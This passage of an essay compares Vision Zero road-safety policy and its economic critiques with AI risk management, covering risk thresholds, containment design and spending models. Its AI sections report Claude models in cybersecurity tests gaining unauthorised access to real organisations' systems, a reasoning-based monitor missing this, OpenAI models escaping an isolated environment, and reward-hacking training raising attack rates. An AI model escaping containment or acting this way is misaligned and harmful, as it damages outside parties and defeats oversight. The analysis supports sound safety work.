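In *Can injury prevention efforts go too far?* (1999), Elvik applied this argument to total mortality. People with lower incomes tend to die younger, so a wasteful policy might kill more people by making the country poorer than it saves on the roads. Using Norwegian data, he estimated that one more person dies for every 25 million to 317 million kroner of lost income, or about $3.5 million to $47.5 million.

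He then designed a hypothetical Vision Zero programme that would cut Norway's road deaths from about 300 a year to about 90. Using the lowest estimate of 25 million kroner per death, he calculated that the programme would cause about 1,355 deaths a year through lost income. Subtracting the 210 road deaths prevented leaves a net increase of about 1,145 deaths a year.

This result depends heavily on using the lowest estimate. At 25 million kroner of lost income per death, 1,355 deaths imply a total loss of about 34 billion kroner a year. The table applies the same total loss to other values per death.

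| Lost income that causes one death | Deaths caused | Road deaths prevented | Net change in deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 million kroner | 1,355 | 210 | +1,145 |
| 161 million kroner | 210 | 210 | 0 |
| 317 million kroner | 107 | 210 | −103 |

Elvik claimed only that a harmful effect could not be ruled out, which is fair, but his figures do not rule out a benefit either. At the top of his range, the programme would save about 100 lives a year.

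It is also uncertain whether higher income lowers mortality. Healthy people earn more, which may explain part of the correlation. Elvik acknowledged that no study fully met the usual criteria for causality, though he thought a causal link more likely than not. Critics add that money spent on road safety is income for the people who do the work. This is only a partial answer, because workers who put a barrier on an empty road could have built something more useful.

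Elvik also argued that minimising deaths above all else would justify a "survival lottery", in which the state kills people chosen at random and gives their organs to several others. This is a weak objection to Vision Zero, because a duty to build safe roads does not imply permission to kill people to lower total mortality.

The economic argument is much stronger as a warning about cost. The programme would lose 161 million kroner for every road death prevented, more than ten times the value Sweden then placed on preventing one. Health services could probably save more lives with that money. But Sweden always limited its spending, so Elvik's argument is stronger against a literal reading of Vision Zero's ethical claim than against the policy Sweden carried out.

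### What cost-benefit priorities would achieve

Elvik did not think Norway and Sweden were already spending their road safety money well. *The economics of road safety* (Elvik, 2008) reports the number of road deaths he had expected in 2012 under different strategies.

| | Norway | Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| Average yearly deaths in the late 1990s | 300 | 554 |
| 2012 with no new measures | 372 | 613 |
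| 2012 under existing policy | 338 | 528 |
| 2012 with cost-benefit priorities | 189 | 316 |
| 2012 with a Vision Zero strategy | 154 | 230 |
| 2012 with every measure used to the maximum | 124 | 180 |

Compared with no new measures, setting priorities by cost-benefit analysis would prevent 183 deaths a year in Norway and 297 in Sweden, about half the expected total in each country. The original Norwegian report, Elvik (1999), stressed that this would not require more spending. Existing policy would also prevent some deaths, and compared with that policy, cost-benefit priorities would prevent 149 more a year in Norway and 212 more in Sweden.

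The Vision Zero strategy would prevent another 35 deaths in Norway and 86 in Sweden, but only by going beyond what cost-benefit analysis could justify. Even using every measure to the maximum would leave both countries far from zero deaths.

Under the cost-benefit strategy for Norway, police enforcement accounted for 72 of the 183 deaths prevented, safer vehicles for 58, traffic control for 33 and road investment for only 16. When Elvik repeated the analysis in 2007, with forecasts for 2020, safer vehicles had become by far the largest contributor, at 91 of 147 deaths prevented. Norway could not achieve all of these reductions alone, because international bodies set the standards for new cars. With only the measures under its own control, it could expect 171 deaths in 2020 instead of 138.

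Both countries later did better than these forecasts. Sweden had 266 deaths in 2010, below the 316 that Elvik forecast for 2012 under cost-benefit priorities, and the count would still be below that with the excluded suicides added back. Norway had fewer than 100 deaths in 2020. Elvik may have underestimated how much cars would improve or overestimated how much traffic would grow, so the lower totals don't show that either government followed his advice. His estimates of the differences between the strategies are probably more reliable than his totals.

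Elvik's 2014 paper also explains why nobody can calculate the best strategy precisely. Norway averaged 236 road deaths a year in 2006 to 2009. The best measures would prevent 164 of these if their separate effects were added together. Allowing for overlap, as in the later study of Norway's fall in deaths, reduced the estimate to between 108 and 120, again about half of all deaths.

### Whether an unreachable goal can be rational

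A common objection is that zero is impossible, and that it is irrational to pursue an impossible goal. Rosencrantz, Edvardsson and Hansson (2007) reply in *Vision Zero - Is it irrational?* that a goal people never fully reach is still useful if it guides and motivates them and they can get closer to it. Political movements have long pursued freedom and justice as goals of this kind.

A goal also has to be reasonably precise to guide action. Rosencrantz and colleagues find that Vision Zero is precise in two of the three ways that matter, because it specifies a direction and an end point but no date. Interim targets can supply a date.

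Defenders also point out that governments set goals in two ways. In economic policy, a government usually compromises first and then announces a goal it expects to reach, such as a modest fall in unemployment. In criminal justice, it sets the ideal first and compromises afterwards, so police forces don't aim for an economically optimal number of murders even though their budgets are limited. Vision Zero moves road safety from the first approach to the second.

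This is a good answer to the charge that the target is irrational, but economists can accept that countries can get close to zero and still ask how much the next step is worth.

A better reason to keep zero as the long-term goal is that the economically optimal number of deaths keeps falling, as Elvik's forecasts suggest. In 1984, cost-benefit priorities implied 350 Norwegian road deaths in 1993. Later analyses implied 189 in 2012 and 138 in 2020. New measures had become available, and some existing ones had become cheaper. With a permanent goal of 350, Norway would have stopped much too early, since it had only 281 deaths in 1993.

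A government can therefore aim for zero in the long run and use cost-benefit analysis to choose what to do next. This would address most of the economists' concerns as long as many measures worth their cost remain unused. The disagreement would matter much more in a country that had already adopted all such measures.

### Freedom, fairness and vagueness

Other critics object to zero on moral grounds. Elvebakk and Allsop both compare driving with other risky activities that people choose freely, such as skiing or swimming, where society accepts some deaths. The comparison is weak because most people have to use the roads, and many victims were travelling carefully when somebody else hit them.

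Critics also complain that Vision Zero is paternalistic. Elvebakk argued that an alcohol interlock restricts freedom more than a law does, because it physically prevents a choice that the law only punishes. But drunk drivers kill other people too, so preventing them from driving is not paternalism. This defence is weaker for helmets and seat belts, which mainly protect the people who wear them.

The complaint about fairness is stronger in American cities. The researcher Do Lee objected that New York's police used Vision Zero to justify punishing immigrant delivery workers, who caused few injuries. In 2017 the police confiscated more than 900 e-bikes and issued nearly 1,800 criminal summonses to riders. Lee's objection concerns how New York enforced the policy, and a city could pursue zero without punishing these workers.

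The goal's vagueness is a more general problem. Elvebakk and Steiro found in 2009 that Norwegian politicians, road officials and campaigners each interpreted Vision Zero differently. When a goal is this vague, parliament can support it unanimously and leave agencies to settle its conflicts with travel time and cost.

Critics of "zero harm" policies in workplaces add that such goals encourage managers to hide injuries. This is less of a risk for road deaths, which are hard to hide, than for counts of serious injuries.

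### Whether numerical targets reduce deaths

Several studies have tested whether countries cut road deaths faster after setting a numerical target. They compare the change in a country that set a target with the change in similar countries that did not. If deaths fell from 1,000 to 850 in the first country and from 1,000 to 950 in the others, this method would estimate that the target prevented 100 deaths.

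relative change = (850 ÷ 1,000) ÷ (950 ÷ 1,000) = 0.895

Deaths in the first country are then 10.5% lower than the comparison would predict.

*Association between setting quantified road safety targets and road fatality reduction* (Wong, Sze and colleagues, 2006) examines 14 countries that set targets between 1981 and 1999. WSP's *Effectiveness of Targets for Road Safety* (2020), a review for the British transport department, reports that the paper's pooled estimate covered nine of these countries. Deaths fell in eight of the nine, and the average reduction was 17.4%.

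Allsop, Sze and Wong (2011), in *An update on the association between setting quantified road safety targets*, later corrected the test that decided which countries were similar enough to serve as comparisons. This lowered the estimated average reduction by two fifths, to 10.4%. They concluded that the main message still held, which is reasonable despite the much smaller effect.

A 2001 study by Elvik found a smaller effect. It covered 15 countries between 1965 and 1999 and put the reduction at 5.6% over an average of seven and a half years, or less than 1% a year. The effect was statistically significant only when he combined many countries and years.

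WSP also made a newer comparison, in which deaths fell from 2010 to 2019 by 23% in countries with targets and by 12% in countries without them. The two groups had performed similarly before 2010, which helps the case for targets. But the group without targets was very small, containing only Britain, Canada, Israel and Switzerland, and Switzerland had one of the largest falls of any country.

Governments choose whether to set a target, just as they choose whether to adopt the Safe System, so none of these studies can separate the effect of a target from the effect of the commitment behind it. Wong and Sze, in *Is the effect of quantified road safety targets sustainable?* (2010), accept that the targets may not themselves cause the fall and describe them as a measure of a government's commitment.

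A target can do little by itself, as France's experience shows. According to the European Commission's *Final outcome targets*, France aimed to halve road deaths between 1997 and 2002. It missed the target by a wide margin, and deaths fell steeply only after the government announced cameras and heavier penalties.

Judging by the studies, numerical targets probably help a little, mostly by making it harder for a government to neglect a plan it has already made. An effect of 5% to 10% over several years would be worthwhile, since setting a target costs almost nothing, but selection could explain much or all of the apparent effect.

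### Interim targets, zero and missed deadlines

These results do not show whether a target of zero works. Sze, Wong and Lee, in *The Likelihood of Achieving Quantified Road Safety Targets*, examined 55 targets that 29 countries set between 1981 and 2009. The average target was a 34% cut over nine years, and the most ambitious was 56%. Evidence that such targets help supports Sweden's interim targets, but it does not show that adding a long-term goal of zero helps further.

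Sze and colleagues found that governments were much less likely to meet targets that required cuts of 4.5% a year or more. The odds of success were 0.11 times those for easier targets, with a 95% interval from 0.03 to 0.46. If an easier target had an 80% chance of success, a harder one would have about a 31% chance.

But whether a country meets a target is a poor measure of the target's value. A country that aims for a 50% cut and achieves 35% has done better than one that aims for 20% and achieves it. Psychologists have found that harder goals usually lead to more effort, provided people are committed to them and able to reach them, but people give up when a goal is too difficult.

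It is unclear whether zero is past that level. The Swedish road research institute VTI published interviews with 20 municipal politicians in 2005, and most considered Vision Zero important but unrealistic. A few thought an impossible goal was meaningless, while others thought zero was the only morally acceptable goal. This suggests that people can support a goal they do not expect to reach, though the interviews don't show whether the goal changed what the politicians did.

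Sweden set no date for reaching zero, so it has no deadline to miss. New York, San Francisco and Los Angeles all set dates and missed them. If a large city will almost certainly miss a deadline whatever it does, people can't use that deadline to tell good work from bad. Missing it also gives residents a reason to distrust the next promise, such as New York's new ten-year deadline.

Missing an interim target is more informative than missing zero, because a government could have met it. Sweden began to track other indicators as well as deaths around the time it missed its 2007 target. Repeated misses are still likely to weaken the effect of targets, because an agency that faces no consequences for missing one has little reason to take the next seriously. By 2020 no EU country seemed likely to meet the goal of halving deaths in a decade, and the EU's next target was another halving. Australia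 missed a much easier target than the EU's and then set a harder one.

WSP recommends that politicians first choose a target and that planners then adjust the measures until their estimated effects add up to it. New Zealand made a similar calculation for its Road to Zero strategy but carried out too little of the plan.

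## What the road record implies for AI risk reduction

When Sweden missed its first interim target, it could count the deaths and change its methods. Nobody can do that with AI catastrophes, because none has happened and the first might be too large to recover from.

Nobody seems to have applied Vision Zero itself to AI, so the arguments for and against it here are new and untested. The closest published comparison, *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), is about blame. In 1965 the American campaigner Ralph Nader attacked the car industry's view that crashes were isolated incidents caused by reckless drivers. Kroll, Smart and colleagues see the same habit in AI, where companies often make a person responsible for checking an automated system, then blame that person when it fails. After an automated Uber test car killed a woman pushing her bicycle across a road in 2018, prosecutors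 charged the safety driver, although the software had also failed to identify the woman correctly.

Like Dobbe (2022) in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, Kroll and colleagues treat safety as a property of the whole system, including the organisation that runs it. This is close to the Safe System's view of responsibility. But Kroll and colleagues think people can only reduce risk, never eliminate it, and they reject talk of existential risk from AI as a distraction from the harm that real systems do.

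### Why zero catastrophes is hard to use as a target

Sweden had 203 road deaths in 2025, which shows how far it is from its target of zero. But every AI developer, including careless ones, has so far met a target of zero catastrophes, so a useful target has to concern the probability of a catastrophe.

A clean record reveals little about that probability. If the chance of a catastrophe is p every year, the chance of n years without one is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

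(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

| Years without a catastrophe | Upper bound on yearly risk | Approximation, 3 ÷ n |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 100% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Thirty years without an event would not rule out a risk of almost 10% a year, or 63% over the following decade, though the actual risk may be lower. This calculation assumes the risk stays constant. If only the last three years involved systems as capable as today's, the earlier years provide little evidence about the current risk, and the upper bound is 63% a year.

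Sweden has hundreds of road deaths a year, yet researchers could not tell whether Vision Zero had a moderate effect there. Judging an AI safety policy by its record of catastrophes would be harder, because there could be none whether the policy was excellent or worthless.

### Tolerable risk

Other dangerous industries set limits on the probability of serious accidents. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk*, a forum post that collects such limits, cites American aviation guidance under which a catastrophic failure should occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Nuclear regulators typically want reactor core damage to occur less than once in 10,000 or 100,000 years. The post argues that the limit for AI should be much stricter than the limit for a skyscraper collapse.

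*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes a common scheme with two limits. Above the higher limit, a risk is unacceptable whatever it costs to reduce. Between the two, the operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. This rule is stricter than an ordinary cost-benefit test, but unlike a literal target of zero, it allows the operator to stop reducing the risk at some point.

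European lawyers have debated a version of Vision Zero for AI. The European Commission's draft AI Act required developers to reduce the risks of high-risk systems "as far as possible". *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (2023) objected that this would let a vague "state of the art" determine how much risk society bears, and argued for a test of what is reasonably practicable. The objection seems right for ordinary products, such as recruitment software. It matters less for extinction risk, because even tiny reductions are worth a great deal. With 8 billion people alive, lowering the chance of extinction by one in a million saves 8,000 lives on average.

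In May 2024, 16 companies signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul. In response, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) advised on where to set the limits. Progress since has been uneven. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer 7% for setting a risk tolerance, because its policy didn't specify how much risk it would accept. The Future of Life Institute (2025) describes a company that sets its numerical limits on test scores. Its model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and must be dishonest less than half the time on a test of honesty. These limits are measurable, but nobody knows what probability of disaster they correspond to.

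The main weakness of any tolerable-risk limit is that it is hard to verify that a risk falls below it. Showing that a risk is below 1 in 10,000 a year would take about 30,000 years without an incident if there were no other evidence. Aviation engineers can test parts and count flights instead. AI developers mostly use capability thresholds, which require extra safeguards once a model can do something dangerous. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* recommends using a risk limit to set these thresholds and then relying mainly on the thresholds. But *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that capability tests measure what a model can do, not how likely it is to cause harm.

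A stated risk limit is still more useful than a target of zero, because outsiders can ask a developer for evidence that it meets the limit. But developers have an interest in setting the limit high, and most participants in the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) thought that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone. The Centre for Future Generations notes that several industries adopted risk limits only after a serious accident. The United States passed its dam safety act in 1978, two years after the Teton Dam failed. Waiting for an accident would be a bad way to regulate AI, because we might not recover from the first serious one.

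### Limiting what a mistake can do

Forgiving design doesn't require an estimate of the total risk. For example, an engineer can install a median barrier without knowing how many drivers will fall asleep. AI developers have comparable measures available.

| Measure | Example | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted permissions | An assistant can read a customer database but not change it | The damage one action can do |
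| Isolation | A test computer has no internet connection | Whom a mistake can reach |
| Reversible actions | Deleted files remain recoverable for 30 days | How long the damage lasts |
| Staged release | 1% of users receive a new model first | How many people a fault affects |

Suppose a fault in a new model seriously harms 1 in 10,000 users. Releasing the model to 100 million people at once would harm 10,000 of them. Releasing it to 1 million first would harm only 100 if the developer finds the fault before expanding the release. Staged release protects much less against a fault that could cause a catastrophe through a single user.

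Forgiving design should also cover careless users. In studies, driver education in schools and courses for licensed drivers had little or no effect on crashes, although the studies did not test the basic requirement to learn to drive. *Beyond "Hallucinations"* (2025) compares good AI design to seat belts and crumple zones, but its claim that cars became truly safe only when society insisted on trained drivers isn't supported by this evidence. Telling people not to trust AI blindly is therefore probably weak protection on its own.

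### The tests that reached outsiders

Anthropic tests how well its Claude models can break into computer systems, and for these tests it removes some of the safeguards in place for ordinary users. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) describes tests in environments built by an outside partner. The models were instructed that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left a connection open. In six test runs, models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic managed to contact two of them, and neither had noticed the access.

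A Safe System planner would expect somebody to misconfigure a test eventually. The more serious fault was that one wrong setting exposed outsiders to harm. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (late August 2026), Anthropic admits that it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense". It paused external cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and resumed them with new rules. Testers should now check that the environment is sealed before every test, state the limits in the instructions, and monitor each run so that they can stop it. Anthropic also moved its riskiest internal tests to stronger isolation. The checks and clearer instructions help prevent mistakes, but only monitoring and isolation count as forgiving design, because they limit the harm when prevention fails.

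Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January. In July it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models. It now thinks the models also misread evidence that they were on the real internet and pursued their task recklessly. When it recreated the most serious incident in a simulation, the model involved took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Better-behaved models help, as sober drivers do, but the surrounding system still has to withstand the remaining failures.

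Extra safeguards help less if they can fail together. Suppose two safeguards each fail once in 1,000 runs. If their failures are independent, both fail in the same run once in a million runs. If one wrong setting also disables both once in 10,000 runs, the joint failure rate is about a hundred times higher. Anthropic found such a link in one kind of monitor, which would have missed the most serious incident because it relied on the model's written reasoning, and that reasoning described the environment as simulated. Steel cable barriers on roads avoid this problem because they stop a car regardless of what the driver believes.

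The road results don't justify relying on design alone. Deaths in France fell soon after the government announced tougher enforcement. Outside inspections with penalties might similarly change how AI developers behave before better designs are ready. Voluntary promises deserve some suspicion, since Sweden's duty on designers remained mostly moral and New Zealand built only a tenth of its planned median barriers in three years.

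### Incidents and indicators as interim targets

Interim targets for AI need something that happens often enough to measure. Anthropic's disclosures suggest some candidates.

| Possible indicator | Anthropic's figures |
|---|---|
| Test runs that gained access to outside systems | 6 of the 141,006 it first reviewed |
| Time before the company noticed | About three months for the earliest incident in the first review, about seven for the January incident |
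| Faulty training environments | More than 10% in a review in spring 2026 |

Counts of AI incidents depend on how many are found and reported, as do Swedish counts of serious road injuries, which rose when hospitals reported more of them. A developer that stops looking will find fewer incidents. Anthropic began its review only after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, and the office of Rep. Greg Casar, a member of the US Congress, complained that nothing suggested Anthropic's own systems would have caught the incidents. Anthropic had usually reviewed only a sample of test records, and a random sample of 1,000 runs would have had about a 4% chance of including any of the six affected runs. Public databases don't solve this, because reporting to them is voluntary and they record incidents in incompatible ways.

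It would be better to set targets for the conditions that prevent harm, as Sweden does with median barriers. A developer could aim to run every high-risk test in an environment that somebody has checked, with a monitor that can stop the test. An outside inspector could verify the share of tests that met each condition, and neither share would improve if the developer stopped looking for incidents.

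The rate of faulty training environments is another promising indicator. Training environments are the tasks on which a model practises, and a faulty one can reward cheating. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating, and in simulations that model was more likely to attack outside systems than the company's ordinary models. This is some evidence that faulty environments affect behaviour, although it comes from one company's experiment on its own models.

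None of these indicators has a known link to catastrophe, whereas more than a hundred studies support the link between speed and road deaths. A developer could prevent 90% of its containment failures without making it any harder for a terrorist to use a model to design a weapon. Interim targets would therefore measure progress against particular dangers, and misuse would need separate targets.

### Where the comparison fails

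Road engineers can design for speeds at which most people survive a crash, such as 30 km/h where cars might hit pedestrians. No comparable number exists for how much capability or access an AI system can have before its mistakes become unsurvivable. Capability thresholds are meant to fill this gap, but they rest on expert judgement about events that nobody has observed.

Road authorities have also learned which barriers work from thousands of fatal crashes, each terrible for the people involved but small for society. A catastrophe that killed most people or permanently ended human control would leave no chance to apply what was learned. Forgiving design cannot make every action reversible either, because nobody can recall a dangerous model once strangers have copied it.

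AI systems change much faster than roads. New car technology takes 15 to 20 years to spread, which gives researchers time to evaluate it, but a developer may replace an AI model within months. Anthropic found by spring 2026 that it was producing training environments faster than it could check them. Evidence that a safeguard contained last year's model may therefore be of little use in judging whether it will contain this year's.

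Drivers don't search road barriers for gaps, but a capable AI system may try many ways out of an isolated environment. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw. Isolation that works against accidents may fail against such a system, so developers have to keep testing it against stronger models.

The comparison with road safety works best for AI harms that are frequent, limited and reversible. Automated cars are an example, and the European Road Safety Observatory's *Safe System Approach* (2022) predicts a public debate about what risk is acceptable in automated traffic. Forgiving design is still sensible where AI could cause a catastrophe, but the road record cannot show how much protection it gives there.

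### How much safety spending buys

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, tries to work out what reducing the risk is worth. Jones, an economist at Stanford, uses the $10 million that American agencies place on preventing one death. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. The right amount to spend also depends on what the money achieves. Jones represents this with a parameter, ξ, defined as the share of the avoidable risk that would disappear if a country spent one whole year's GDP on reducing it. His model then amounts to:

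remaining risk = unavoidable risk + avoidable risk × (1 − ξ)^(years of GDP spent)

In his main example, the risk of extinction over ten years is 1%, half of it is avoidable, and ξ is 0.5. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP each year, or 1.58 years of GDP over the decade. Since 0.5^1.58 is about 0.33, this removes two thirds of the avoidable risk and lowers the total from 1% to 0.67%.

| Effectiveness, ξ | Best yearly spending, share of GDP | Avoidable risk removed |
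|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 7.2% | 15% |
| 0.5 | 15.8% | 67% |
| 0.8 | 12.5% | 87% |

The best amount of spending falls again at high values of ξ because each reduction in risk costs less. If ξ is below about 0.15 and nothing else changes, the best amount in the model is zero. Jones assumed these values rather than estimating them from data. In his 10 million simulations, which varied ξ from 0 to 0.99 along with the other main parameters, the best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP but was zero in a third of the runs. Gilson (2026), who interviewed him for Stanford, lists the effectiveness of mitigation among the main unknowns.

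Road results cannot supply the missing value of ξ. The Dutch programme cost about €5.3 billion over ten years, slightly less than 1% of one year's GDP. If it cut yearly deaths by 20%, Jones's formula would put ξ at almost exactly 1, above the top of his range. The national studies of Sweden, whose better-fitting estimates show no benefit, would put it at 0. Neither figure applies to AI. Dutch engineers were buying proven measures against a familiar danger, and nobody can sensibly extend their results to spending a hundred times as large.

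The road record is more useful as a warning against treating ξ as fixed. Elvik estimated that Norway could prevent about half its expected road deaths by choosing better measures, without spending more, so effectiveness depends heavily on which measures a government chooses. It also depends on whether those measures are carried out. If ξ is 0.5 for money spent as planned but half the money produces no working safeguards, the effective value falls to 0.29.

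Some of the best road measures cost little public money. The main drawback of a lower speed limit is longer trips, and the main drawback of slower AI development would be delayed benefits. Lashkari points out in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* that safety investment is hard to separate from the pace of AI development, since most proposals for reducing the risk affect both. Jones's calculation takes that development as given. If safety spending were ineffective, the optimal amount in his model would be zero, but the case for slowing AI development could be stronger.
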